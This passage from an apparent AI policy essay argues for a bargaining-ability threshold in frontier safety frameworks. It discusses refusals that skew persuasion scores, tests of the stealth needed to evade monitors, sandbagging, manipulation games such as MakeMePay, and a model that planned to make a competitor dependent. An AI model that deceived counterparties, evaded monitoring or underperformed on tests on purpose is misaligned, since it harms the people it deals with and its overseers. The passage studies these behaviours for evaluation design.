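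Refusals explain part of this. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every conversation in MakeMePay. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, so the scores did not distinguish unwillingness from inability. Excluding refusals and empty answers raised the average correlation only to 0.34.

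Some refusals are harder to spot. In one test that required models to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64 percent of its answers. When it did argue as instructed, it succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with a median of 63 percent for all models. A threshold on the overall score would have missed one of the best persuaders in the group.

When a company releases a model that only it can modify, the model's refusals count as a safeguard. They offer much less protection once someone finds a way round them or retrains a model whose weights are public. A threshold therefore has to specify whether it applies to the model as released or to what the model could do without its refusals.

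### Testing the abilities that scheming needs

Phuong and colleagues took a more direct route in 2025 and tested for two abilities that a model would need to scheme, meaning to pursue a hidden goal while its overseers believe it is obeying them. One is stealth, which includes noticing how people monitor the model and finding ways around that monitoring. The other is situational awareness, the model's ability to work out and use facts about itself and its surroundings. They found no cause for concern in the models of the time, but those models are now well out of date.

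A model that negotiates faces a different opponent from one that schemes against its overseers. The buyer of a bicycle expects the seller to push for a high price, while an overseer expects the model to follow instructions and may be able to read its logs, code and reasoning. Shi and colleagues sort deception by its audience, which can be developers, evaluators or users. A bargaining opponent is not a developer or an evaluator, the two audiences that matter most for loss of control.

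Evaluators also learn more when a model fails a stealth test than when it fails a negotiation test. If a model is trying its best and still can't get past a monitor, it probably can't scheme successfully against that monitor, whatever its goals. But a model that negotiates badly could still be very good at hiding a flaw in a program.

Bargaining tests cover some skills that solitary stealth tests miss. A test in which one model tries to slip past one monitor would not show whether the model can recruit other agents, as in the Hugging Face attack, or make a competitor dependent, as Claude Fable 5 planned to do. This is a reason to use both kinds of test.

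### The case for a bargaining threshold

Money earned in a negotiation can be counted without a model to judge the result. Persuasion tests often rely on a model to judge how convincing an attempt was, and in one test that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, replacing the judge produced a ranking that correlated at only 0.73 with the original. Evaluators who measure money still have to decide what to count, though, and MakeMePay has two winners depending on that choice.

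Bargaining tests can also stay difficult as models improve. A fixed exam cannot distinguish between models that answer every question correctly, but a tester can always bring in a stronger negotiator. If the opponents change, winning 55 percent of the surplus in 2026 will not represent the same skill as winning 55 percent in 2028, so at least some opponents would have to stay the same from year to year.

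Human baselines would make a threshold easier to explain, because most people can understand what it means to out-negotiate business students, as GPT-5 did in one case. OpenAI's old persuasion levels also used human comparisons. But a threshold such as "bargains better than a professional" would first require a study of how well professionals bargain.

The best argument for a negotiation threshold is that a model that can reliably get good terms from people can gather money and influence, which are useful to a criminal who controls the model or to a model that nobody controls. On this view the score measures a harmful ability directly, whether or not bargaining is linked to scheming, so it matters less that the $10,000 cut-off on Vending-Bench could not separate honest models from liars.

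The difficulty is that the gain per deal may be small compared with the losses that safety frameworks address. In Project Deal, Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. At that rate, an agent would need about 373 million sales to gain an extra $1 billion, the level at which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a loss as severe, provided it comes from a single incident. Larger contracts would reach that total in far fewer deals, but a small advantage spread over millions of deals is closer to a problem for competition and consumer law than to a catastrophe.

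### Objections and replies

Companies want agents that bargain well, so a threshold could single out a developer's best commercial product and give it a reason to weaken the rule. The same problem arises with biology and cybersecurity, which OpenAI tracks even though it expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from them. If a model crosses one of OpenAI's High thresholds, the company must add safeguards before release but can still sell the model. The comparison is imperfect because a model can refuse to help with a weapon and still be useful to a biologist, whereas a fraudster and an honest seller may both ask for help getting a higher price. Safeguards for bargaining would therefore have to focus on false claims and on who controls the money.

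The result also depends on the opponent. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Make Me Pay*, an open version of OpenAI's test, the tester can choose a guarded or a generous mark as the con artist's target. The guarded mark is told that the con artist will try to deceive it and that it must never pay, while the generous mark is told to give its money away as soon as possible. The same model could therefore appear far more skilled as a con artist against the generous mark than against the guarded one.

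A tester can fix this by giving every model the same opponents and instructions. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the model that played the target in two of their tests, the new rankings correlated at 0.77 and 0.83 with the old ones, so changing the opponent may not alter rankings much. But they reran only 20 items per test, and neither test was about manipulation. Stable rankings also aren't enough for a threshold, because a gullible opponent can raise every model's score above it without changing the models' order.

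Prompts are harder to set permanently, as the Diplomacy experiments showed. Evaluators usually deal with this by searching for the strongest result a model can produce, and OpenAI regards even that result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A third worry is that a model might lose on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer for its tracked risks is to find a test that overcomes sandbagging or else assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. For bargaining, testers could train a copy of the model with rewards for good deals. A sudden jump in its score after very little training would suggest that the model already had the ability. A slow rise would be ambiguous, because such training can also teach a model to bargain better, as it did in the SocialRL experiment.

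Testers could also compare the score with the model's general ability. A model that does well at mathematics, coding and planning but keeps selling below its own limit deserves a closer look. The cause may be innocent, such as the forgetfulness that Andon Labs suspected in Opus 4.8.

Finally, developers could train for the test, a danger that Vending-Bench acknowledges. A company that advertises its agents wants a high score, while one that wants to avoid extra safeguards has an incentive to teach its model to play badly whenever it recognises the official game.

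Private cases that change regularly would make both strategies harder. The two incentives also partly cancel out, because a company can't easily tell customers that its agent gets the best deals and tell a regulator that the agent can't negotiate. This is true of few other dangerous abilities, since companies don't advertise how well their models would help someone build a weapon. These competing incentives wouldn't help with models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

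### What a defensible design would specify

The objections have workable replies if the threshold measures a model's ability to gain money and leverage from others, but they would be much harder to answer if a developer used the score to decide whether a model was scheming. Developers should therefore state the narrower purpose and use tests of stealth and situational awareness to assess scheming.

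The opponents should include a fixed group of models that play the same roles every year, from trusting to guarded, and a second group that testers update as models improve. Some opponents should be people. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), which adapts MakeMePay, gives human participants an imaginary $100, and an AI agent tries to get them to hand it over in up to 10 rounds of conversation. People may be more careless with imaginary money than with their own, so using small amounts of real money, with the participants' informed consent, would give a better estimate.

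For the human baseline, experienced negotiators should face the same opponents as the models and play both sides of every case, since some roles are easier. More games would make the measured win rates more precise. The UK AI Security Institute page on MakeMeSay reports a small check with 20 games and a win rate of 35 percent, which has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The 1,600 games that OpenAI used for its o1 model would cut this to about 2 points at best. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The same rule would suit bargaining, with enough games that it doesn't flag every model.

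Testers should draw out the model's full ability before they compare it with people. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this as a common feature of these policies. For bargaining, it would mean trying several strong prompts, letting the model plan in private, and testing a version that rarely refuses. Testers should report that result beside the released model's score, because the gap shows how much the score depends on the model's refusals.

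Testers would need to measure deception separately. They could run each case twice, once with instructions to be strictly honest and once with permission to deceive, and check every claim against what the model knew. The difference in earnings would be a rough estimate of how much the model can gain by lying, since models don't always follow such instructions. A third run with no instructions about honesty would show how often the model lies by default.

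The last part is the action. OpenAI already uses a two-step process that would fit. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", and a model that reaches one may go through a slower investigation that can include outside experts and studies with people. A bargaining score is cheap enough for the first step and too ambiguous for anything more. What happens next could depend on both results:

| | Deception adds little to earnings | Deception adds a lot |
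|---|---|---|
| Below skilled human negotiators | Release as usual | More honesty training, then a new test |
| Level with them or better | Spending limits and monitoring of deals | Full investigation, with no release until safeguards are in place |

GPT-6 Astra could belong in either column, because nobody has published a test of what it could earn by lying.
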